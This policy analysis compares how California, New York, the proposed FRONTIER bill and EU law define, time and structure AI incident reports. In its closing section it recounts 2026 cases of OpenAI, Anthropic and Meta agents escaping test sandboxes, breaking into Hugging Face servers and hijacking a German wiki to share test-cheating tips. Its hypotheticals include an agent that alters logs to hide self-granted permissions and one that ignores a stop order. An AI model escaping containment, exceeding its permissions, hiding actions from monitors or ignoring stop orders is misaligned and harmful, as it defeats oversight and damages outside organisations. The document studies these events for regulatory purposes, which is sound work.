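If developers must report an event only when it causes harm, they and regulators can usually check whether it qualifies. Hospital staff can confirm whether a patient died, but engineers can argue for weeks about whether a model was out of control. Developers also do not have to report alarming events that turn out to be harmless.

A test based on whether an event "results in" an injury works badly for stolen model weights. A developer can't recall a copied file, so a warning is most useful before the thief uses it. The developer can discover the theft but may never learn that an injury months later, in another country, involved its model, because only the thief may know of the connection.

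Companies can also exploit a reporting condition that poorly matches the danger. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key, which made the data readable. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, though fewer complaints need not mean fewer breaches.

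Removing the harm requirement makes the remaining words more important. Neither the state laws nor FRONTIER defines "loss of control". In California the missing definition matters only when somebody has been injured, but under FRONTIER the phrase alone would decide whether the developer must report. An agent might keep working for a minute after an engineer tells it to stop, or use a password it was not supposed to use. Some developers would report both events and others would report neither. FRONTIER neither requires nor allows the Under Secretary to define the term by rule, so Congress should add a definition to the bill. "Unauthorized access" is clearer but very broad, since it could cover a curious employee who opens a file of weights without permission.

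The rival U.S. House of Representatives bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers dangerous capabilities, including the ability to greatly speed up the development of more advanced AI without prompting. A press release on Capitol Releases also lists attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The government would learn of risks earlier, but developers would have to report predictions about what a model could do, and experts often disagree about such predictions.

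### Direct and indirect causes

Article 3(49) covers harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads. Indirect harm is included because much AI software advises a person who then makes the decision. If only direct causes counted, a provider could blame the doctor, recruiter or loan officer for almost any harm. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image and a physician relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, harming the patient. In another, a credit scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. The link between the system and the refusal meets the causation test, but one refused loan is probably not a serious incident unless it is part of a wider pattern of discrimination.

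Indirect causation is harder to investigate. The provider of the imaging software would have to judge whether the physician would probably have made the same mistake without it. The draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users, and limits the duty to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is foreseeable that a physician would rely on a wrong reading given with high confidence, but probably not that someone would use the same software to diagnose animals.

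For a catastrophe, the American texts require that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the harm, which allows for other causes, including human ones. They have no general phrase like "directly or indirectly". They exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model made no material contribution. They also exclude the risk from information that a user could have found elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could therefore argue that a bomb-maker would have found the same instructions with a search engine, and an authority would need the full record of the conversation to check.

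### Tests and internal use

Developers test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and a duty to report every instance of misbehavior this produces could discourage thorough testing. The three American texts therefore exclude from reporting any deception that occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit" it.

The exception may not cover deception that occurs in a test designed to measure something else. For example, if a developer is testing how well a model finds software flaws and the model unexpectedly hides some of its actions from the monitoring system, the deception may still count as a reportable event because the test was designed to measure hacking skill. Companies might be tempted to describe their tests more broadly after the fact, and a dated test plan would help an investigator see what the test was for.

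The exception also applies only to deception. If a model escapes during a test and injures someone, California and New York require the developer to report the escape. FRONTIER would require a report even without an injury. The bill would therefore probably cover an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the EU, lawyers dispute how far the AI Act covers unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

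The American texts cover incidents involving internal use, because each requires the report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use. This makes sense for frontier models, since developers often use their most capable models for months before releasing them and may give them access to source code and company servers. Confidentiality rules can address the usual objection, that reports would expose unreleased products, without exempting the incident.

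Under the EU's high-risk rules, a company that builds a system for its own use can also be a provider. For example, an employer that writes its own recruitment software and discriminates with it could have a serious incident even if it never sells the software.

### Whether to report, log or ignore near misses

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. At that ratio, an authority that receives 20 reports of harm a year could also receive 6,000 reports of near misses if developers had to report them. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harm, which is a reason not to ignore them.

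The Commission requires a "widespread infringement" to be a serious incident as well before it must be reported under Article 73. Near misses are therefore not reportable through this category, even though it covers conduct that is merely likely to harm people in several countries.

Other EU laws also require reports of potential harm. Operators of essential services must report cybersecurity incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if they have not. Medical device makers must report serious incidents that might have led to a death. EU lawmakers therefore chose a narrower definition for the AI Act, and European regulators already handle reports of potential harm in other fields.

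As a compromise, a developer could log every near miss, send the authority periodic totals, and produce the details on request. The totals would show whether near misses were becoming more common without an official having to read about each one. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would supply some of the evidence. Because the developer would classify the events itself, the authority would need to inspect a sample of the underlying records.

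Voluntary channels can collect reports of incidents that a mandatory duty doesn't cover. California encourages developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models too small for its mandatory duty, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, a principle that aviation's confidential reporting schemes follow.

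### Three invented cases

In the first case, thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers. Six weeks later, nobody has found any sign that the thieves have used the model.

In the second case, a hospital's emergency triage software ranks several seriously ill patients as low priority. They wait for hours, and two need surgery they would have avoided with prompt treatment.

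In the third case, a frontier model works as a coding agent inside the company that developed it. It gives itself extra permissions, then alters the activity logs to hide this from the monitoring system. No test is under way, and nobody gets hurt.

| Case | SB 53 | RAISE | AI Act, Article 3(49) | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen but not used | No: nobody has died or suffered injury | No, for the same reason | No: none of the listed harms has happened | Yes: theft is enough |
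| Triage system delays treatment | No: too few victims for a catastrophe, and no loss of control in the ordinary sense | No, for the same reasons | Yes: serious harm to health, indirectly caused | No, for the same reasons as SB 53 |
| Model deceives monitoring outside a test | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition | No: none of the listed harms has happened | Yes, on the same condition |

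The theft of the weights can also be reportable in the EU under the separate duty in Article 55. The Commission's template for Article 55 reports includes the theft of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer following the template would therefore have five days to tell the AI Office about a theft that it does not have to report to California.

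The triage case depends on how the law classifies the software. If it is a medical device, the manufacturer reports the injuries under medical device law and needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Consistently ranking patients from one ethnic group too low might be such a breach, though the Commission may not count several patients in one hospital as large scale. If the software is not a medical device, the provider would report the surgery under Article 73 once the duty applies. The American laws leave this case to health regulators and the courts, even if the software runs on a frontier model.

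A developer must report a model's deception only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hidden access to the systems that store the model's own weights probably does, because the model could use it to copy itself out of the company, but hidden access to a scratch folder probably doesn't. Many cases will fall between these, and the developer makes the first judgement. California's July 2025 wording would have required a report for both kinds of access, which would have produced some trivial reports but let the authority judge the risk for itself.

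### Whether low thresholds produce too many reports

Officials who receive too many reports may miss the important ones. For this reason, the Commission reads the fundamental rights category narrowly, so that authorities do not receive information about incidents that need no action. Wei and Heim also warn that defect reports can overwhelm a system if most are really product complaints.

The risk of too many reports depends heavily on who must report. Thousands of companies may provide high-risk systems in the EU, and hiring and credit software makes so many small errors that a duty to report each one would be unmanageable. But few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and theft of a frontier model's weights should be rare, so removing the injury requirement for theft would probably add only a handful of reports a year. Loss of control could add many more if it covered every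 case of an AI agent not following instructions, which is another reason to define the term.

Authorities can also improve how they sort reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single contact point for reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it sends each report to the responsible agency. An AI authority could use a similar system to separate reports of model theft from complaints about rude chatbots. It would still need staff who understood the technical reports.

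High thresholds, by contrast, can leave an authority unaware of a danger until people are injured. Supporters of California's approach can reply that the state can also learn of dangers from large developers' risk summaries and reports from the public. Safety employees can also report serious dangers to the attorney general, with protection against retaliation.

These sources may not reveal a theft of model weights. The summaries cover the developer's own use of its models, so they need not mention a theft, and smaller frontier developers don't have to send them. Members of the public are unlikely to know about a theft, and an employee may reasonably hesitate to report one without going through the company. A direct duty to report the theft is simpler and more reliable. A harm threshold combined with periodic totals is easier to defend for ordinary errors in high-risk systems, which are much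 more numerous.

### When the developer has broken a rule

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the companies using the system.

The provider must tell the market surveillance authority only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then immediately investigate the causes, and describe the non-compliance and any corrective action to the authority. If recruitment software on the market lacks a page of its technical documentation, the provider can add the page without telling the authority. If the provider discovers that the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, it must tell the authority, even if no employer has yet rejected anyone because of it.

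Article 20 can therefore cover defects and near misses that Article 73 leaves out. A provider that looks only at the definition of a serious incident could overlook this duty. According to Latvijas Banka, the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems apply from the same postponed dates as incident reporting.

The US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), a bill known as AIRIA, would have created a comparable duty for a smaller group of systems, which it called "critical-impact". These were more sensitive than its "high-impact" systems and would have been subject to risk assessment and certification. A developer that found its critical-impact system out of compliance would have had to notify the Commerce Department and correct the problem, but developers of high-impact systems would have had no equivalent duty.

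California and New York do not require developers to report their own breaches, though New York can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework. Under FRONTIER, an independent auditor would describe any material departures from a large developer's framework in a yearly report, and the developer would send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary.

An auditor has less reason than the developer to play down a breach. But under yearly audits alone, the government could go most of a year without learning of a breach that began the week after an audit. A duty to self-report can let the government learn of a breach sooner, but it also gives a company a reason not to look too closely for problems.

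## Setting the deadline and meeting it

A report's due date depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts. California allows 15 days from discovering an incident. New York allows 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from having good reason to believe it has. AI regulators have little experience with such deadlines, but European data protection authorities have enforced a 72-hour one since 2018. A company under cyberattack, much like an AI developer, may need weeks after noticing something odd to find out what happened.

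### Six cybersecurity rules

| Rule | Who must report | Clock start | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU data protection law) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Missing details in phases |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | Operators of important services, such as energy and cloud computing | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report a month later |
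| DORA (EU law on digital resilience in finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classification of the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month later |
| SEC rule (US securities regulator) | Companies listed in the US | Finding that the incident is material to investors | 4 business days | Amended filing once missing details are known |
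| CIRCIA (US law, not yet in operation) | Critical infrastructure companies | Reasonable belief; for a ransom, the payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Updates when substantial new information emerges |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice at 72 hours, then a final report |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are the newest and began on 11 September 2026. They cover products from baby monitors to apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), so an AI company that sells a downloadable coding tool could have to comply. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in its factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a manufacturer files once on the agency's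 platform. The notice goes automatically to ENISA and to the national response teams wherever the product is available.

The CRA Single Reporting Platform was ready only just in time. On 3 September, Brombach (2026) wrote in *CRA Reporting* that it was not yet available, and on 14 September, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it was live.

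The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has not yet required any private company to report. Congress passed it in March 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). White House reviews normally last up to 90 days, which would run to 30 December.

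Much of the delay came from disagreement over scope. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, companies objected that the proposed definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports. California avoided a similar wait by writing the deadline, the definition and the contents of the report into the statute.

### Five possible clock starts

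A reporting deadline can run from when the event occurs. This suits actions the company takes itself, such as paying a ransom, which is the only case where CIRCIA uses this trigger. It works badly for hidden events. IBM's 2025 survey of breached companies put the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days, so a deadline running from the intrusion would often pass before anyone knew about it. A company can't postpone the date of an occurrence, but it can dispute it, for example by arguing over whether a slow leak occurred when the first file was stolen or the last.

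California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the statute's words as Counsel Stack reproduces them. A developer can delay discovery by monitoring its models poorly, which gives it an incentive not to look for incidents. It can also argue that it first found only an anomaly, and discovered the incident later, when it understood that the anomaly met the legal definition. The reporting provision does not settle whether discovery means finding the anomaly or recognizing it as a critical safety incident.

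Under most of the EU rules, the deadline starts running when the company becomes aware of the incident. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. The company can prolong that investigation, or leave the knowledge with people who don't handle reporting.

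A researcher reported a bug to Twitter in late December 2018, and staff at its US business had recognised a possible data breach by 3 January 2019. The Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for the data, heard only on 7 January and notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day. The Commission decided that the notice was late because the subsidiary should have known by 3 January. An AI developer could miss a deadline in the same way if contractors or overseas staff review flagged conversations and are slow to pass on what they find.

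Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must also connect the harm to its model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the 15-day reporting period for serious harm to health starts when the developer becomes aware of "the model's involvement". A developer might read about an injury in the news and take weeks to establish that its model had contributed. For critical infrastructure, the Code also covers cases where the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, so waiting for proof is harder to justify.

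**Reasonable belief.** The clock starts when the facts would persuade a sensible person, whether or not the company has formally reached a conclusion. CIRCIA uses this test, and New York includes it. A developer can't delay the clock by cancelling a meeting, but it might by scattering the evidence among several teams, because each could honestly say it had seen only a fragment. The Cyber Resilience Act has a more demanding test for exploited flaws. It requires "reliable evidence" that an attacker has abused the flaw, as quoted by Brombach, so a manufacturer with strong suspicions but no proof may be able to wait.

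**Determination.** The clock starts when the company decides that the event qualifies. This start is the easiest to prove, since there will usually be minutes or an email, but also the easiest to delay, because the company chooses when to decide. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. DORA adds a reporting limit of 24 hours from awareness, but this does little to stop a slow classification, because a bank that first classifies an incident as major after the 24 hours has four hours from the classification to report it.

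New York's legislators changed what starts the reporting deadline. The original RAISE Act started it when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her memo described an agreement to start the deadline when the developer had "made or reached the determination" (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's summary, the final version uses determination as the trigger but keeps reasonable belief as an alternative. Without that alternative, a developer could have postponed its deadline by prolonging its legal deliberations.

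Reasonable belief is probably the best point at which to start the clock for AI incidents, because it leaves time for a real investigation without letting the company decide when the investigation is over. The authority still has to reconstruct what the company knew on each day. It would help if developers had to state when they first noticed the event, when they confirmed it and when they judged it reportable. The only date California and New York require in a report is the date of the incident, so an official can't tell from the required contents alone whether the report arrived on time.

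### What a developer can know at 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days

Staged reporting lets an authority learn of an incident early without forcing the company to guess at the cause. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning mainly covers whether somebody may have acted maliciously and whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and the company doesn't have to give the root cause until the final report.

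An AI developer could follow much the same timetable. After 24 hours, it should usually know which product was involved, roughly what the model did, whether the model is still doing it, and whom to call at the customer. It may not know whether the model, an attacker or the customer's settings caused the incident.

By 72 hours, engineers should have identified the model version, collected the main logs, and listed the permissions and software tools the model had. They can describe what they have done to contain the problem, such as revoking passwords or switching off a feature. Any count of victims will be provisional, especially if other companies run products on the model and hold their own records.

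Fifteen days is enough to test possible explanations for an incident. Engineers can replay the inputs on a copy of the system and check whether removing a particular instruction or permission prevents the behaviour. Models often respond differently to the same input, so a single replay without the behaviour is weak evidence, and the team may need hundreds of replays. But if the fault lies in training, finding it could take months.

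New York's shorter deadline looks practical, at least for the limited information the state requires. Within three days, a developer can usually give the date, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Explaining why the incident qualifies is harder. For example, experts could reasonably spend a week deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

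California's longer period gives developers time for that analysis, with fewer interruptions to the engineers containing the problem. But a provisional answer on day 3 would help an authority more than a polished one on day 15, provided the developer may correct it without penalty.

### What the reports contain

New York requires the same four items as California, according to IRMI: the date, the reasons for reporting, a short description and any link to internal use. Neither list includes the model's name, the number of people harmed, the cause or the developer's response, though a good description would cover most of these. Amending a report is optional in New York, as it is in California. A New York developer that later learns more "may submit an amended report", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

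The European Commission's template for models with systemic risk is much more detailed. act legal lists nine items. The first report contains seven of them, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- the start and end dates, or estimates
- the harm, and the people or groups affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
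- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer must record that information is missing, so the AI Office at least knows what to ask about next. The developer's recommendation to the authority is a useful item that the American lists lack. For instance, a developer might know that other companies use the same vulnerable software and ask the authority to warn them.

The root cause analysis and the description of related patterns can wait for later reports. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses, so the AI Office could learn about earlier near misses that the developer did not have to report when they happened.

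The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives a developer 60 days after resolving an incident to submit a final report. It defines an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer largely decides when it has done enough, so it has some control over the deadline for the final report. However, it must send updates every four weeks until then, which limits the value of any delay.

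The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar weakness. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a patch or other corrective measure becomes available, so a manufacturer that is slow to fix the flaw also gets longer to explain it. For severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice, regardless of the manufacturer's progress. An AI law could combine the two approaches and require a final report after the fix or after six months, whichever comes first.

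Good later reports depend on records the developer kept before the incident. act legal explains that the Commission wants developers to track relevant information continuously, because it is easily lost or overwritten before anyone notices a problem. Developers must keep the documentation for at least five years. They may also group several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, which would spare the AI Office separate notices about the same fault.

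The Commission adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A developer's lawyers will probably share that doubt when they edit the description of the chain of events.

### What companies send when the deadline is short

European companies reported an average of 443 data breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before, according to an annual survey by the law firm DLA Piper. The increase could reflect more breaches, more willingness to report them, or both. The figures don't show how many notices arrived after the 72-hour deadline or how many companies failed to report.

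A short deadline can encourage companies to report before they know whether they need to. After the SEC's rule took effect in December 2023, some listed companies used the form's section for material incidents to disclose attacks they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked them to use a different section. Investors had been struggling to tell serious attacks from precautionary notices. An AI authority could avoid this confusion by letting developers mark a first notice as provisional and withdraw it later.

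According to act legal, the Commission's template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official handling several incidents could easily mistake an old report for the current one.

Better forms can make reports easier to compare. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a revised form with more specific questions about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour. Mascellino reports that CISA expects better data to help it connect related attacks that would otherwise look separate. The EU's data protection board adopted a common template for reporting breaches in June 2026 and opened it for consultation, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

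California's "short and plain statement" is free text. Officials can read every report if only a handful arrive each year, but with more they would need agreed categories to notice that three developers had described the same failure in different words.

### Moves towards longer deadlines and fewer portals

The EU may soon extend the best-known cybersecurity deadline, the GDPR's 72 hours, to 96 hours. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the member states want the change. The proposal is in the data half of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July.

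The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the limit remains 72 hours.

The extra day would matter most at weekends. A company that becomes aware of a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday must now report it by 5 p.m. on Monday. Under the change, it would have until 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The Council would also require companies to notify the authority only when a breach probably poses a high risk to people. At present they must report every breach unless it is unlikely to pose any risk. Raising this threshold would probably reduce the authorities' workload far more than the extra day would. The EU's data protection bodies supported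 both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense.

The argument for relaxing the GDPR applies poorly to frontier AI. Data protection authorities receive hundreds of notices a day, many of them about minor errors such as an email sent to the wrong person. California and New York already exclude almost everything short of an injury, so few developers will have to file, and only about serious incidents.

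Companies complain at least as much about duplicate reporting as about short deadlines. One cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, "each with its own clock and definition", according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* in its account of a panel held by Congress's audit office. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements.

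The European Commission proposed a single reporting portal in November 2025. According to LexBlog (2025), ENISA would run it, and companies could file once to report under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Council prefers one portal in each country. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes this as a way to respect differences between national laws, though a company with customers in several countries would gain less from it.

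Either version would be of limited help. White & Case (2026) quotes a lawyer, Hickman, who expects a limited effect because some duties will fall outside the portal and regulators in several countries could still pursue the same company over the same facts. The AI Act is not among the laws that LexBlog names, so an AI developer whose model leaked personal data would probably still have to report separately to the AI Office. A shared portal also doesn't change each law's deadline, so a company that files once must meet the earliest one.

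### A worked example

A hypothetical AI developer sells an agent that manages heating and ventilation for warehouses. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the agent runs on the developer's own frontier model.

- **Day 0, Tuesday 8 June 2027, 10 a.m.:** an engineer sees an alert that the agent kept sending commands after an operator told it to stop.
- **Day 3, Friday 11 June, 10 a.m.:** the engineering team confirms that the commands shut off ventilation at a customer's warehouses in Buffalo, New York, and Rotterdam. One worker at each site inhaled leaking refrigerant and spent several days in hospital.
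- **Day 6, Monday 14 June, 10 a.m.:** after a weekend of argument about whether the developer had "lost control" of the model, a committee decides that the incident is reportable.

The table gives the deadline for the first report under each rule, depending on which day starts the clock.

| Rule | From day 0 (anomaly) | From day 3 (confirmation) | From day 6 (decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | Friday 11 June, 10 a.m. | Monday 14 June, 10 a.m. | Thursday 17 June, 10 a.m. |
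| California, 15 days | Wednesday 23 June | Saturday 26 June | Tuesday 29 June |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, 15 days | Wednesday 23 June | Saturday 26 June | Tuesday 29 June |
| EU Code if a worker had died, 10 days | Friday 18 June | Monday 21 June | Thursday 24 June |

The reporting period most likely starts on Day 3 under all three sets of rules. By then the developer knew about the injuries and its model's part in them, which counts as awareness in the EU and probably as discovery in California. In New York, that knowledge was enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, so the report was due at the hour the committee reached its decision. If the New York period ran only from determination, the developer would have had until Thursday.

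An authority could argue for day 0 if the customer had emailed the developer's support desk about the injured workers that morning and nobody had passed the message on. The Irish regulator's reasoning in the Twitter case would favour the earlier date. New York's report would then have been due on Friday 11 June, before the committee first met.

More urgent facts would also bring the deadlines forward. Suppose the engineers had found on Friday that the agent could still shut off ventilation in occupied buildings, with an imminent risk of death. Both states would have required the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, by 10 a.m. on Saturday. If the agent had instead seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the Code's two-day deadline would have fallen on Sunday 13 June. The committee would have met after both deadlines.

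The simplest course is to send everyone a factual first notice by Monday morning. If the developer instead waits until 26 June to report to the AI Office, its first update is due by 24 July. If it resolves the incident on 20 August, the final report is due by 19 October. California and New York require nothing further by a fixed date.

The developer in this example lost three days because nobody could make a decision over a weekend. A named person with authority to file a provisional report would have prevented the delay, but outsiders can't easily tell which developers have one. In a late 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

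Some companies had arrangements they had not published in full. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating them and staff on call. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and government contacts for use within 24 hours, and that it had held at least one full emergency drill in the previous year. These are the companies' own accounts, but an authority could easily request and check a drill that included a timed mock report.

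## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems. No American law required the companies to report this, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did. OpenAI announced its part in the best-known incident, the breach of Hugging Face, two days after the alert that led its staff to the cause. But staff had already seen warning signs for weeks, and the company disclosed another episode, on a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it.

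### The incidents and their dates

The Hugging Face breach, which injured no one, began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

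Other OpenAI agents had already taken over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents had made more than 15,000 edits and used the pages to swap tips on cheating in tests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, dates the agents' first posts to 24 May.

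Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Meta also disclosed that one of its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | OpenAI agents start posting on the German wiki |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages on an internal system and reaching the internet without permission |
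| June | The wiki's moderators start deleting the agents' pages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
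| 19 July | A further alert prompts a wider investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| Days later | Anthropic and Meta disclose their incidents |
| 4 August | Outside testers report more incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the wiki episode |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it |
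| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed a report on the wiki |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more incidents and a voluntary reporting framework |

In some incidents, outside testers were running the developer's model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 actions documented by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. OpenAI (2026) said that two testing partners had seen its models act beyond the limits set for a test. The reporting laws bind the developer, which may not learn of an incident until the tester reports it. Testing contracts should therefore set a deadline for testers to notify the developer.

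### How long disclosure took

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices unusual agent activity (about 26 May) | Public disclosure, 21 July | 56 |
| First alert, 27 June | Public disclosure, 21 July | 24 |
| Second alert, 5 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 16 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| Alert that led to the cause, 19 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 2 |
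| First posts on the wiki, 24 May | OpenAI confirms the episode, 5 September | 104 |

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened, and most of the delay came earlier. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". A similar failure was central to the Twitter case in Ireland.

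The alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came before the break-in at Hugging Face. The 24 and 16 days in the table therefore run from missed warnings and do not show how late a report was.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI informed the AI Office. OpenAI's public timeline of the incident lists none of these notices, so outsiders can't use it to check whether regulators heard before the public did.

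It is also unclear when OpenAI learned about the wiki. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials knew "weeks" before the story appeared on 4 September. OpenAI gave no date when it confirmed the episode, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The Nightingale collective, the researchers who found the posts, noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site. They inferred that employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The posts ran for roughly two months, so if the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew by about the end of July, five weeks before the company confirmed anything. The evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date.

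Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into agent activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch, although the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up. By 9 September, researchers had found agents that seemed to be OpenAI's on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Reporting an incident to an authority helps these site owners only if the authority or the developer also tells them.

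### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

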